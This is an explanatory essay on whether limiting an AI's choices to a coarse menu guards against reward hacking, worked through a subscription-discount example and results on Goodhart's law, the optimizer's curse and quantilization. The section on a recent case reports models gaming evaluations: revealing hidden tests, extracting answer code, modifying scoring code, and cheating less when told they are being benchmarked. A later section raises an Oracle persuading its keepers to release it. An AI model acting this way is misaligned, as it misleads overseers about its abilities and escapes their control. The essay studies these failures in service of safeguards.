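# Coarse action spaces as a safeguard against exploitative optimization in AI

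## Proxies, exploits and the choices open to an AI

Coarsening an AI's choices means replacing its options with a smaller set, so that it has less precise control. A pricing system might choose among a few tiers instead of naming any number, or a software agent might pick from a fixed menu of commands instead of typing anything. Coarsening is meant as a safeguard when an AI optimizes an imperfect measure of success and finds choices that score well but do harm. Some of those choices require more precision than the smaller set allows, so the AI can no longer make them.

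An AI's *action space* is the set of all choices it can make at one step. For a chess program, these are the legal moves in the current position. For a language model working at a computer, they include nearly anything it can write. A *policy* is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation, which may involve chance. Many current systems acquire their policies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the system receives a numerical reward for its actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

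The *true objective* is what the designer wants. Computers can seldom measure it, so designers have the AI optimize a *proxy*, a score that can be measured. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives examples such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. An *exploit* is a choice or policy that raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. Most of the literature calls this reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs but rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can raise its score by hiding things under tables.

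The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen even to a measure that was good to begin with, because a proxy can track the true objective closely over the behaviour people normally see and fail only on unusual behaviour that an optimizer finds.

### The discount example

A company sells a yearly subscription for $100, and each subscriber costs it $75 to serve. An AI sets each subscriber's renewal discount, anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. The company wants lasting profit and fair treatment of its customers, but lasting profit takes years to observe and fairness is hard to measure. It therefore scores the AI on the number of renewals, which it can check every morning.

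If the AI can set discounts to the hundredth of a per cent, its action space for each subscriber holds 5,001 values. Suppose it gives 100 subscribers the same discount. With some invented renewal rates, the results might look like this:

| Discount for everyone | Renewals (the proxy) | Profit per renewal | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 70 | $15 | $1,050 |
| 20% | 80 | $5 | $400 |
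| 30% | 86 | −$5 | −$430 |
| 50% | 92 | −$25 | −$2,300 |

From 0 to 10 per cent, renewals and profit rise together, so a manager who watched only renewals would do no harm. Above 10 per cent, renewals keep rising but profit falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in the training of language models in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality; later, strong optimization pushes the model towards unusual outputs, on which the score is unreliable. They call a proxy misspecified if it doesn't preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the outcomes. Renewals fail this test, because they rank the five discounts 50, 30, 20, 10, 0, while the order by profit is 10, 0, 20, 30, 50. Almost any practical score fails it too, but often this doesn't matter, because the optimization is too weak to reach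 the outcomes that are ranked wrongly.

Fairness appears nowhere in the table. The AI could withhold discounts from the company's most loyal customers, who renew anyway, without losing a point.

Giving everyone a 50 per cent discount is a *broad exploit*, meaning that a wide range of choices would work, so an AI can reach it with only a few crude options. Every discount above 25 per cent loses money on each renewal, and such discounts are easy to find. The exploit exists because the score leaves out what the discounts cost.

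In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied omissions of this kind mathematically. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the AI's proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two into the proxy. As the system optimizes, overall value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers pick.

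The theorem behind this is that if the AI's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could lower one of those attributes slightly to increase something the proxy counts and score higher, so the state would not be final. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the person's welfare ends up below any chosen level. Roughly, no feasible state may combine an extreme value of one attribute with a decent overall result, and the neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough.

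In the discount example, the neglected attribute is the profit on each renewal, and the 50 per cent limit sets its floor. The AI pushes profit down to that floor, which limits the company's loss to $2,300. The theorems also assume that the AI can change the world in any way that resources allow. Coarsening removes that freedom, so the theorems do not show what a coarsened AI would do.

The billing software in the example also has an error that counts each renewal twice at a few exact discounts, the largest of which is 17.35 per cent. At that discount, about 78 of the 100 subscribers renew, and the AI's score is 156. This is a *narrow exploit*, one that works only for a small, exact range of choices. At 17.34 or 17.36 per cent, the score drops back to about 78. Nobody would choose 17.35 per cent by thinking about customers, but an AI that tries thousands of values and keeps whichever scores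 best may well find it. It will then offer that discount to everyone, including subscribers who would have stayed at full price. Profit is about $600, compared with $1,050 for a flat 10 per cent discount, and the company plans its year around 156 renewals when it has only about 78.

### Four discounts in place of thousands

Now let the AI choose only 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Which flaw does this remove?

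Restricting the AI to four values prevents it from exploiting the billing error, provided that none of the four triggers it. The proposal is appealing mainly because the company does not need to know that the error exists. If it knew that 17.35 per cent triggered the error, it would fix the software.

The AI still gets its best score from a blanket discount, now 30 per cent for everyone, which wins 86 renewals and loses $430. That is much better than losing $2,300, but the improvement came from cutting off the top of the range, not from the gaps between the permitted values. A *cap*, an upper limit that leaves fine choice below it, would have had the same effect on the blanket discount, because an AI free to pick any value from 0 to 30 per cent would also have picked 30. The four-value menu is both a cap and a coarsening, so it is easy to attribute the cap's effect to the coarsening.

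When both flaws are present, the unrestricted AI chooses the billing error, because it produces 156 counted renewals and the blanket discount produces only 92. The company makes about $600. The restricted AI cannot use the billing error, so it chooses the blanket discount and the company loses $430. A menu can therefore block a narrow exploit and still leave its owner poorer, if the AI's next-best way to score is worse for the owner than the exploit it blocked.

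The menu also costs the company money when nothing is wrong. Suppose a subscriber would renew at a 12 per cent discount but not at 10. The unrestricted AI can offer 12, and the company earns $13. With the menu, the AI must either offer 20, which earns $5, or offer 10 and lose the customer. These differences add up across a large customer base, and they are the reason for having an AI set individual discounts.

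A company in this position could instead repair the score by counting profit as well as renewals. It could also leave both the score and the action space alone and have the AI optimize less hard. In quantilization, for example, the AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions. Repairing the score is usually the right remedy where it is possible, but somebody has to foresee the exploit or catch it, and that has proved difficult even for professional test designers.

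### A recent case

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI (METR, 2026). The tests used software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The true objective was to solve each task within the rules, and the proxy was a success recorded by the evaluation software.

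Sol found several ways to raise the proxy alone. On one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests used to judge its work. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, which is too wide to be useful. The three calculations differ only in how they treat the exploits, and METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

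METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that some models modified the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an existing answer. They did this even though the designers had tried the tasks out on people and language models beforehand, partly to make them robust to cheating.

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had run with the same testing software, but cheating is common among other models too. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time on computer security tasks, and more capable models showed no clear tendency to do it more or less often.

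Training seems to help a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra, released about ten weeks after METR published its Sol tests, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. By November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security company Gray Swan, showed cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, was 18.6 per cent.

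The low figures deserve some caution, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the same is true in other environments, some models cheat more in ordinary use than their test results suggest.

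How easily an AI can exploit a proxy depends a good deal on the size of its action space. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an AI agent that can write and run code can act on its surroundings very flexibly, which gives it many unintended ways to get a passing score. Wang and colleagues add that when capable models act in open-ended spaces and can reason about how they are evaluated, reward hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs that designers can fix one at a time.

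Restricting Sol to four prepared edits would have kept it from hiding an exploit in a submission, but it would also have kept it from doing most of the software tasks, which require the freedom to write any program. The discount AI loses much less from a restricted menu. The menu costs the company a few dollars on some customers, but the AI still prices subscriptions tolerably well. Most uses of AI fall somewhere between these two, and the question for each is when removing fine choice removes more harm than value.

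## What it means to coarsen an action space

A coarsening maps each action in the full action space A to one action in a smaller permitted set B, and maps each action in B to itself. In the discount example, A holds 5,001 discounts and B holds 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Each discount is mapped to the nearest of the four, so everything between 5 and 15 per cent becomes 10, and the AI can no longer offer one customer 12 per cent and another 10.

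Engineers have long used the same construction, called quantization, to turn sound into digital signals. Rounding off is its oldest example. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, define a quantizer by a set of cells, which cover every possible input without overlapping, and one output level for each cell. A designer therefore has to decide which actions to merge and which single action replaces them. With the four discounts, everything from 25 per cent up falls into one cell. On a blanket discount, the company breaks even if 25 per cent replaces that cell, loses $430 if 30 per cent does, and loses $2,300 if 50 per cent does.

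The map can also depend on the situation. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where the single coarse action "advance the free leg" moves the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. A button marked "loyalty discount" might likewise give one subscriber 5 per cent off and another 20 per cent. So to settle what an AI can do, somebody has to fix what each action does in each situation, as well as the list of action names.

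The effect of rounding also depends on when it starts. Suppose the company starts rounding the AI's requests after the AI has settled on 17.35 per cent, the discount that triggers the billing error. The request becomes 20 per cent and the company makes $400. But if the AI goes on learning with the rounding in place, it will learn to request more than 25 per cent, which now scores best, and the company will lose $430, as it would with an AI that picked from the four discounts directly. A trial that adds rounding to an AI that has finished learning can therefore make the safeguard look better than it is.

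### Four kinds of limit

*Resolution* is how closely spaced the permitted values are. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) lowered it in a traffic simulation by rounding the acceleration that an AI requested for a car to the nearest multiple of a step, ε. A larger ε gives a lower resolution.

A cap limits the *range* of actions. A cap at 30 per cent turns a request for a 42 per cent discount into 30 and leaves lower requests unchanged. If discounts could be any real number, infinitely many would remain under the cap, so "smaller" in the definition must mean that B contains only some of the actions in A, even if it doesn't have fewer. A cap barely fits the definition, because it merges the values above the limit but preserves every distinction below it. It therefore helps to call this kind of limit a cap and to use "coarsening" only for limits that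 widen the gaps between allowed values.

Some caps limit how much a value can change at each step, but not the value itself. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 ways for an AI to command a robot arm. In several, each command could shift the arm's target by only a limited amount. That prevents a sudden lurch, but many small shifts in the same direction can still move the arm a long way.

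The third limit is the *number of options*. Tiers are ordered, but the items in a menu, which is a finite list, need not be. An epidemic simulation that Pan and colleagues also used has both. Its social distancing rules come in five stages, and each day the AI can tighten them by one stage, relax them by one stage or leave them alone. It therefore needs four days to get from the loosest rules to the strictest.

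On an evenly spaced scale, fixing any two of these three limits fixes the third. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Quantizers with Error Feedback* (2016) describes a quantizer by its step d and its range from −L to L, with 2^b levels for b bits. The number of levels is roughly the range divided by the step, or 2L/d. For example, four evenly spaced discounts from 0 to 30 per cent are 10 points apart, but if the same four had to cover 0 to 50 per cent, they would be nearly 17 points apart. Uneven tiers, such as 0, 5, 10 and 30 per cent, give the designer more freedom.

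*Timing*, the last of the four, concerns how often the AI may act. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) defines a version in which the AI consults its policy only at every k-th step and repeats its last action in between. The AI keeps all its options at each decision, but fewer sequences of actions are possible, so the map here acts on whole sequences. The paper shows that this is equivalent to leaving the policy alone and changing the environment so that every action lasts k steps. It also shows that holding actions can never raise the best achievable score, though it can make a good policy easier to learn.

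### Counting the options

A choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among four discounts carries at most 2 bits, and a choice among 5,001 carries at most about 12.3. A predictable choice carries less. If the AI offers everyone a 10 per cent discount every day, today's offer carries no information.

An AI that chooses among K actions T times can produce Kᵀ different sequences, which carry at most T × log₂ K bits. If it chooses one of four company-wide discounts each day for 30 days, there are 4³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion billion. The table compares the four kinds of limit, assuming that no multiple of five triggers the billing error.

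| Limit | Options per decision | Decisions in 30 days | Most bits in 30 days | Is 17.35% available? | Is 50% available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,001 | 30 | 369 | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution: multiples of 5% | 11 | 30 | 104 | No | Yes |
| Range: at most 30% | 3,001 | 30 | 347 | Yes | No |
| Number: 0, 10, 20 or 30% | 4 | 30 | 60 | No | No |
| Timing: one decision a month | 5,001 | 1 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

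The timing limit leaves by far the fewest bits, yet both the billing error and the ruinous blanket discount remain available. It would slow down an AI that had to find the error by trial, since trying every discount at one a month would take more than 400 years. The cap leaves nearly all the bits but removes the worst of the losses. A bit count therefore measures how much choice an AI has, but is a poor guide to how much harm any one choice does.

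Options multiply in the same way when an AI makes several choices at once. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) surveys how programmers simplify video game controls for AI players. The version of Doom used in one competition has 38 buttons, each either pressed or not, which makes about 275 billion combinations even before counting its five continuous controls. The winner of one track reduced these to six actions, and the winner of another to 256. They did this to make learning easier rather than to make the AI safer, and most research on coarse actions has the same aim.

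Repeated choices can also undo a coarsening, because their options multiply. In the method of *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an AI divides a range into a few intervals, picks one, divides that one again and so on. With three intervals and three rounds, it never faces more than three options at once, yet it ends up in one of 27 intervals. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) states that with B intervals and L rounds, the AI reaches a resolution of B to the power L by evaluating only B × L options. However, it can't correct an early mistake in a later round.

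Seven successive choices among four options are enough to pick out any of the 5,001 discounts, because 4⁷ is 16,384. A company that installed such a system could truthfully say that its AI only ever chose among four options, yet have no protection from the billing error. It makes sense to count the options at the point where the action takes effect, treating all the choices that together set one discount as one decision.

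### Methods that sound similar

Restricting an AI's information is a separate safeguard from coarsening its actions. Rosas sets separate limits on how much information about the situation and about the action reaches the simplified problem, so a designer can tighten either alone. For example, an AI that has no information about a subscriber can still offer 17.35 per cent, while an AI limited to four tiers may have the subscriber's entire history and can use it to choose the tier.

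Rounding the reward does not coarsen the action space either, because every action remains available. Rounding can hide small differences in score between actions. But if the company reported renewals to the nearest ten, the billing error would score 160 and the 50 per cent discount 90, so the AI would still exploit the error.

With language models, "quantization" usually means storing the model's weights (the numbers inside it) with fewer bits to save memory. This may make the model perform a little worse, but it doesn't limit what the model can write.

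Quantilization is very different from quantization, despite the similar name. Jessica Taylor devised quantilization at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. A quantilizer picks from a trusted range of actions called its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting these actions by how likely a person is to take each one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. It then divides the probabilities of the kept actions by q so that they add up to one again, with an adjustment for the action at the threshold. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

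Suppose the company's sales staff used to offer exactly 17.35 per cent once in every 10,000 renewals. A quantilizer with q set to one tenth would offer it once in 1,000, since nothing scores higher. The four-item menu rules it out, but an AI using the menu always takes the highest-scoring item, whereas a quantilizer does not. A designer could use both methods, since the menu restricts which actions are available and quantilizing limits how strongly the AI favours the highest-scoring ones.

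### Text, tools and two-item menus

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary. Under the rule of counting actions where they take effect, this does not coarsen its action space. Text usually affects the world only once it is finished and a person reads it or a computer runs it, so the actions to count are whole passages. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, each choice carries less than 17 bits, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens.

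AI agents that use software tools are harder to classify. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the language model only proposes actions. The model selects an action type from a finite list and fills in the parameters. A separate program, which contains no language model, then allows or denies the proposal. If that program works correctly and every action must pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action of a type that isn't on the list.

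That guarantee covers the types of action, but whether the action space is coarse also depends on their parameters. "Set discount", with a field that accepts only 0, 10, 20 or 30, adds four options. "Send email", with a field for the message, adds as many options as there are possible messages, and a list of ten tools that includes one such field is about as open as the field itself. The design allows limits on parameters, because it assigns types to them and its checks can take them into account. The designer still has to make the parameter types narrow, and some tools are useless without free text.

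A menu can also be as coarse as possible and still be dangerous. If the discount AI can only choose between "renew on the usual terms" and "cancel every subscription", it has one bit per decision and cannot exploit an error at 17.35 per cent, but it could quickly put the company out of business. The definition of coarsening allows this menu, so if a short list is safe, something besides its length must make it safe.

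### Two reasons a short list might be safe

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an AI that can only answer questions, which they call an Oracle. They fear that a very capable Oracle could write an answer that persuades people to release it, and they assume that at least one such answer exists. One of their remedies is the low-bandwidth Oracle, which must choose its answer from a permitted list. They suggest either ensuring that no answer on the list could lead to an escape, or estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones.

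The first relies on people vouching for each answer, while the second relies on the makers' argument that so few bits leave no room for a harmful answer, so nobody has to read them. At 5 bits the difference hardly matters, since a person can read all 32 possible messages in a few minutes. At 20 bits there are more than a million, so the makers have to rely on their estimate.

In the discount example, the two grounds address different flaws. The gaps between the four discounts exclude the value that triggers the billing error, but the loss-making 30 per cent discount is still available. Anyone who checked the four discounts against the cost of serving a subscriber would remove it, and the AI's best remaining choice, 20 per cent for everyone, earns the company $400. Inspection would have revealed the billing error only if somebody had tested the software at that value.

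The claim that fewer options leave less room for error and the claim that people have inspected every option need separate arguments. The first depends on where the errors are. It works best if errors are rare and the permitted values have no special connection with them. This is not always so, because software often fails at zero or at a maximum, and a designer is quite likely to include those values in a menu. The second claim depends on whether the inspectors can recognize a harmful option and foresee the situations in which the AI will use it, since an option like the "loyalty discount" can affect different customers differently.

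Neither approving every possible message nor estimating a safe message length covers combinations of messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that 5 bits is the longest message anyone can be confident is safe, and that someone has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two Oracles could supply 5 bits each. But people who have approved all 32 possible 5-bit messages have not approved the 1,024 possible pairs, and each pair is 10 bits long, twice the length estimated to be safe.

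The two arguments also have different implications for adding options. If a menu is safe because it has few places for error, every new discount adds another chance of error. If it is safe because people have inspected the options, the company can add as many discounts as its staff can properly check, and a menu of 500 sound options is safer than a menu of two that nobody has checked.

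## The argument that fewer options leave less to exploit

A company that relies on a short list without inspecting every option needs some reason to expect fewer harmful errors on it. The argument has four premises:

1. Many harmful exploits are narrow.
2. An AI that can reach an exploit will find it.
3. A coarse set of options misses most narrow exploits.
4. The coarse set still contains options nearly as good as the best in the full set.

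If all four are true, coarsening removes exploits that the AI would have used, and it costs little.

How narrow an exploit is depends on where it comes from. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Circling takes little precision, so a crude set of steering commands would probably have allowed it. The paper also mentions a circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. That trick probably depended on fine details of the circuit, so a coarser set of designs might well have excluded it. As in the discount example, software bugs tend to produce narrow exploits, while omissions from the score tend to produce broad ones. Only experiments, such as Pan and colleagues' traffic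 simulation, can show how common each kind is.

The premise that the AI will find the exploit is doubtful for weak optimizers. Suppose the discount AI changes its offer in small steps and keeps any change that brings more renewals. It may never land on 17.35 per cent, because nothing in the scores at 17.34 and 17.36 indicates an error between them. Coarsening would then block an exploit that the AI would not have found anyway. The premise is more plausible for more capable systems, since an AI that tries every value or reads the billing code will find the error. Coarsening also makes broad exploits easier to find, since an AI with four discounts needs only four trials to learn that the largest one wins the most renewals.

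The last premise holds only if good options need less precision than exploits. This is reasonable for discounts, because if 11 per cent is ideal, 10 per cent will do nearly as well. It is not reasonable for computer programs, because a program that works needs about as much precision as one that cheats, and changing one character can break either.

### The chance that a grid hits a flaw

The premise that a coarse set misses narrow exploits is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the permitted discounts are h percentage points apart, and the score has a flaw, a stretch w points wide where it is badly wrong. If the company positions the grid of discounts at random, every stretch of length h contains one permitted value, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that a permitted value lands in the flaw is therefore w/h if w is smaller than h. For a flaw 0.1 points wide and discounts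 10 points apart, the chance is 1 per cent. If the flaw is at least as wide as the gap between discounts, the grid always hits it.

This 1 per cent is the chance that a grid includes a discount in the flaw. Once the company has fixed a grid that does, the AI can use that discount every day. A company that drew a new grid each month would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting the flaw at least once in 100 months, although each hit would last only a month.

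The grid is also more likely to hit a flaw when there are more of them. With 50 separate flaws of this width at random places, the chance that it hits at least one is about 40 per cent. The chance is lower when an exploit needs several exact values at once. Suppose the AI sets both a discount and a contract length, and each grid has a 1 per cent chance of including the value an exploit needs. The chance that a flaw requiring both values can be exploited is then 1 in 10,000, but for a flaw that depends on the discount alone it is still 1 in 100.

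All of these figures are based on the assumption that the grid's position is independent of the flaw's. Even if that is true at first, it may not stay true, because people write new software around the options in use. Once the company offers only 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, somebody may add a loyalty bonus that starts at 20, and any mistake in that bonus will occur at a permitted value. The company could draw its discounts at random, say 3.7, 13.7 and 23.7, but this would make them independent only of existing flaws, not of those people add later.

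### Choosing the best of many estimates

The discussion so far has assumed a score that is wrong in only a few places. Most real scores are slightly wrong everywhere, and a larger set of options then causes a different problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if no single estimate is biased, the winning estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to win if its error is favourable.

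Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, because its estimate is unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

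In the simplest case, all the options are equally good and their errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated by the largest error, which averages 1.03 for 4 options, 2.51 for 100, and 3.85 for 10,000. The overestimate grows slowly, becoming less than four times as large when the number of options rises from 4 to 10,000.

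The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. For three equally good options, the overestimate averages 0.85. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced Smith and Winkler's original figure of 0.22. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. Discounts of 10 and 20 per cent differ in true value much more than discounts of 10 and 10.01 per cent do, so a small error is less likely to put them in the wrong order. This seems to favour coarse sets, although choosing wrongly between 10 and 10.01 per cent costs the company almost nothing.

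### Why a worse overestimate can come with a better choice

Under the optimizer's curse, the chosen option tends to fall short of its score, but it may still be a good choice. If the true values also vary, as independent standard normal draws, and each score is the true value plus the error, then value and error contribute equally to a high score on average. The chosen option's true value therefore averages half its score. With 4 options, the best score averages 1.46 and the chosen option's true value averages 0.73. With 10,000 options, these averages rise to 5.44 and 2.72.

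The company with 10,000 options overestimates the value of its choice by much more than the company with four, but it is still far better off. If it cut its options to four, it would lose about two standard deviations of real value and gain only more accurate expectations. This is a serious objection to the general claim that fewer options are safer.

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar result in *All I know is Goodhart* without assuming bell curves. If a designer knows only that the true objective differs from the proxy, and considers each possible difference as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel out and maximizing the proxy is the best the designer can do. Armstrong argues that people usually know more than this. In his example, a factory wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. With the opposite error, the true objective would be twice the number of metal pieces minus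 the number of nails, which nobody wants. Anyone who expects maximizing the proxy to do harm already believes that some errors are more likely than their opposites.

Rare, very large errors make a larger menu worse. Suppose the score is exactly right, except that one option in 1,000, at random, has a bug that adds an enormous random amount to its score. If the menu contains any options with the bug, the AI chooses one of them, and its true value is no better than average. Otherwise, the AI chooses the best option. The table compares this with the previous case. In its last column, every option with the bug is also harmful and has a true value of −5.

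| Number of options | True value of the choice: normal errors | True value of the choice: rare bugs | True value of the choice: rare, harmful bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

The argument for fewer options works when bugs are rare. An AI with 10,000 options almost certainly finds a bug. The company is better off if the AI has only four options, and better off still if it has 100, even if the bugs do harm. The best number depends on how common the bugs are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

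### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes them much more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed errors in a measure affect selection. In its model, the measure is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and somebody keeps only the options with the highest measure.

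If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the measure becomes less informative as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. Stricter selection eventually does harm if the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The average value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply until the selected options are no better than random ones. Once the goal is near its limit, only the error can push the measure higher, so the options with the most extreme errors score highest.

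But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure stays excellent no matter how strict the selection is. This may be true for an investor whose returns come mostly from a few enormous successes, and a coarse menu of options could exclude exactly those successes.

The number of options at which selection turns harmful also varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give two cases in which the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's. If the goal has an upper limit, picking the best option starts to do harm at roughly 256 options. If the goal and the error both follow power laws, but the goal's has a thinner tail, the harm starts only at about four million. A designer therefore can't work out a safe menu size just from how well the measure tracks the goal on ordinary options.

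Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results and apply them to language models. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the options above a cut-off falls back to the average of all options as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average above the cut-off keeps rising. "Catastrophic" in the title means that all the gains from optimizing disappear. The outcome is worse than an average choice only if something else is wrong, as with the harmful bugs in the table.

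Strictly speaking, a finite menu can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its errors have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call errors effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

They also tested two reward models, programs that score text by how much people would like it. Companies use these scores as proxies when training language models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences in one test and 16,000 texts written by a language model in another. The scores looked consistent with light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. This is some evidence against the argument for fewer options, at least for proxies of this kind, although no test could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

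Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that optimizing hard against reward models lowers the true quality of the text. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent one. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected options returns to zero.

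*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. In this case, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Heavy tails are therefore not the only danger, nor do they reliably indicate how great the danger is. A designer also has to check whether the score most overrates the worst options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one situation where this seems to happen. A simple algorithm recommends content to a user, and the measure used to tune it underestimates how far the user's tastes will drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8, which many designers would accept. The best setting, 0.31, achieved 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measure, 0.19, achieved 986. A coarse set of settings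 might include either one, both or neither.

### Errors that neighbouring options share

The calculations for 100 or 10,000 options assumed that every option has its own independent error. This is rarely true when the options are points on a scale, such as discount sizes. If the score overrates a 20 per cent discount because it omits the cost of discounts, it overrates a 20.01 per cent discount by almost exactly the same amount.

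Smith and Winkler illustrate the optimizer's curse with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one option is overestimated, and the decision-maker will then choose an overestimated option. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50 per cent and the curse disappears, because choosing between the options no longer selects for error.

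Suppose the error changes so slowly that two discounts have clearly different errors only if they are about 10 points apart. The range from 0 to 50 per cent then contains about six separate errors. The average overestimate will be closer to the 1.27 expected for 6 independent options than to the roughly 3.7 expected for 5,001. Changing the step from a hundredth of a point to 10 points therefore removes thousands of options but hardly any separate errors.

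Coarsening therefore helps mainly against errors that differ sharply between neighbouring options, such as the billing error. It helps less with the omission of cost from the score, which affects neighbouring options similarly.

### Harms that the score leaves out

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* reproduces Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that fully optimizing a proxy drives the goods it omits to their minimum. The proof relies on arbitrarily small trades, which a coarse set of actions may not offer.

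In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither good can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Starting from 3 of each, a total of 6, an AI that can choose any allowed values ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

If the AI can choose only whole numbers, it raises happiness to 4, which uses 16 of the 20 units. It can't go to 5, which would need 32. The remaining 4 units are enough for a beauty of 2, and the AI would gain nothing by lowering beauty. The total can therefore stay at 6, although the score doesn't prevent the AI from letting beauty fall to zero anyway.

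A step of 2.1 is coarser but protects less. The AI can now choose a happiness of 4.2, which uses about 18.4 units and leaves too few for even one step of beauty. It ends with no beauty, almost the same result as with no grid. The finer grid's protection came from a gap that happened to block the last profitable trade. A designer would have to know about the omitted good to put the gap there on purpose, and could then add that good to the score instead.

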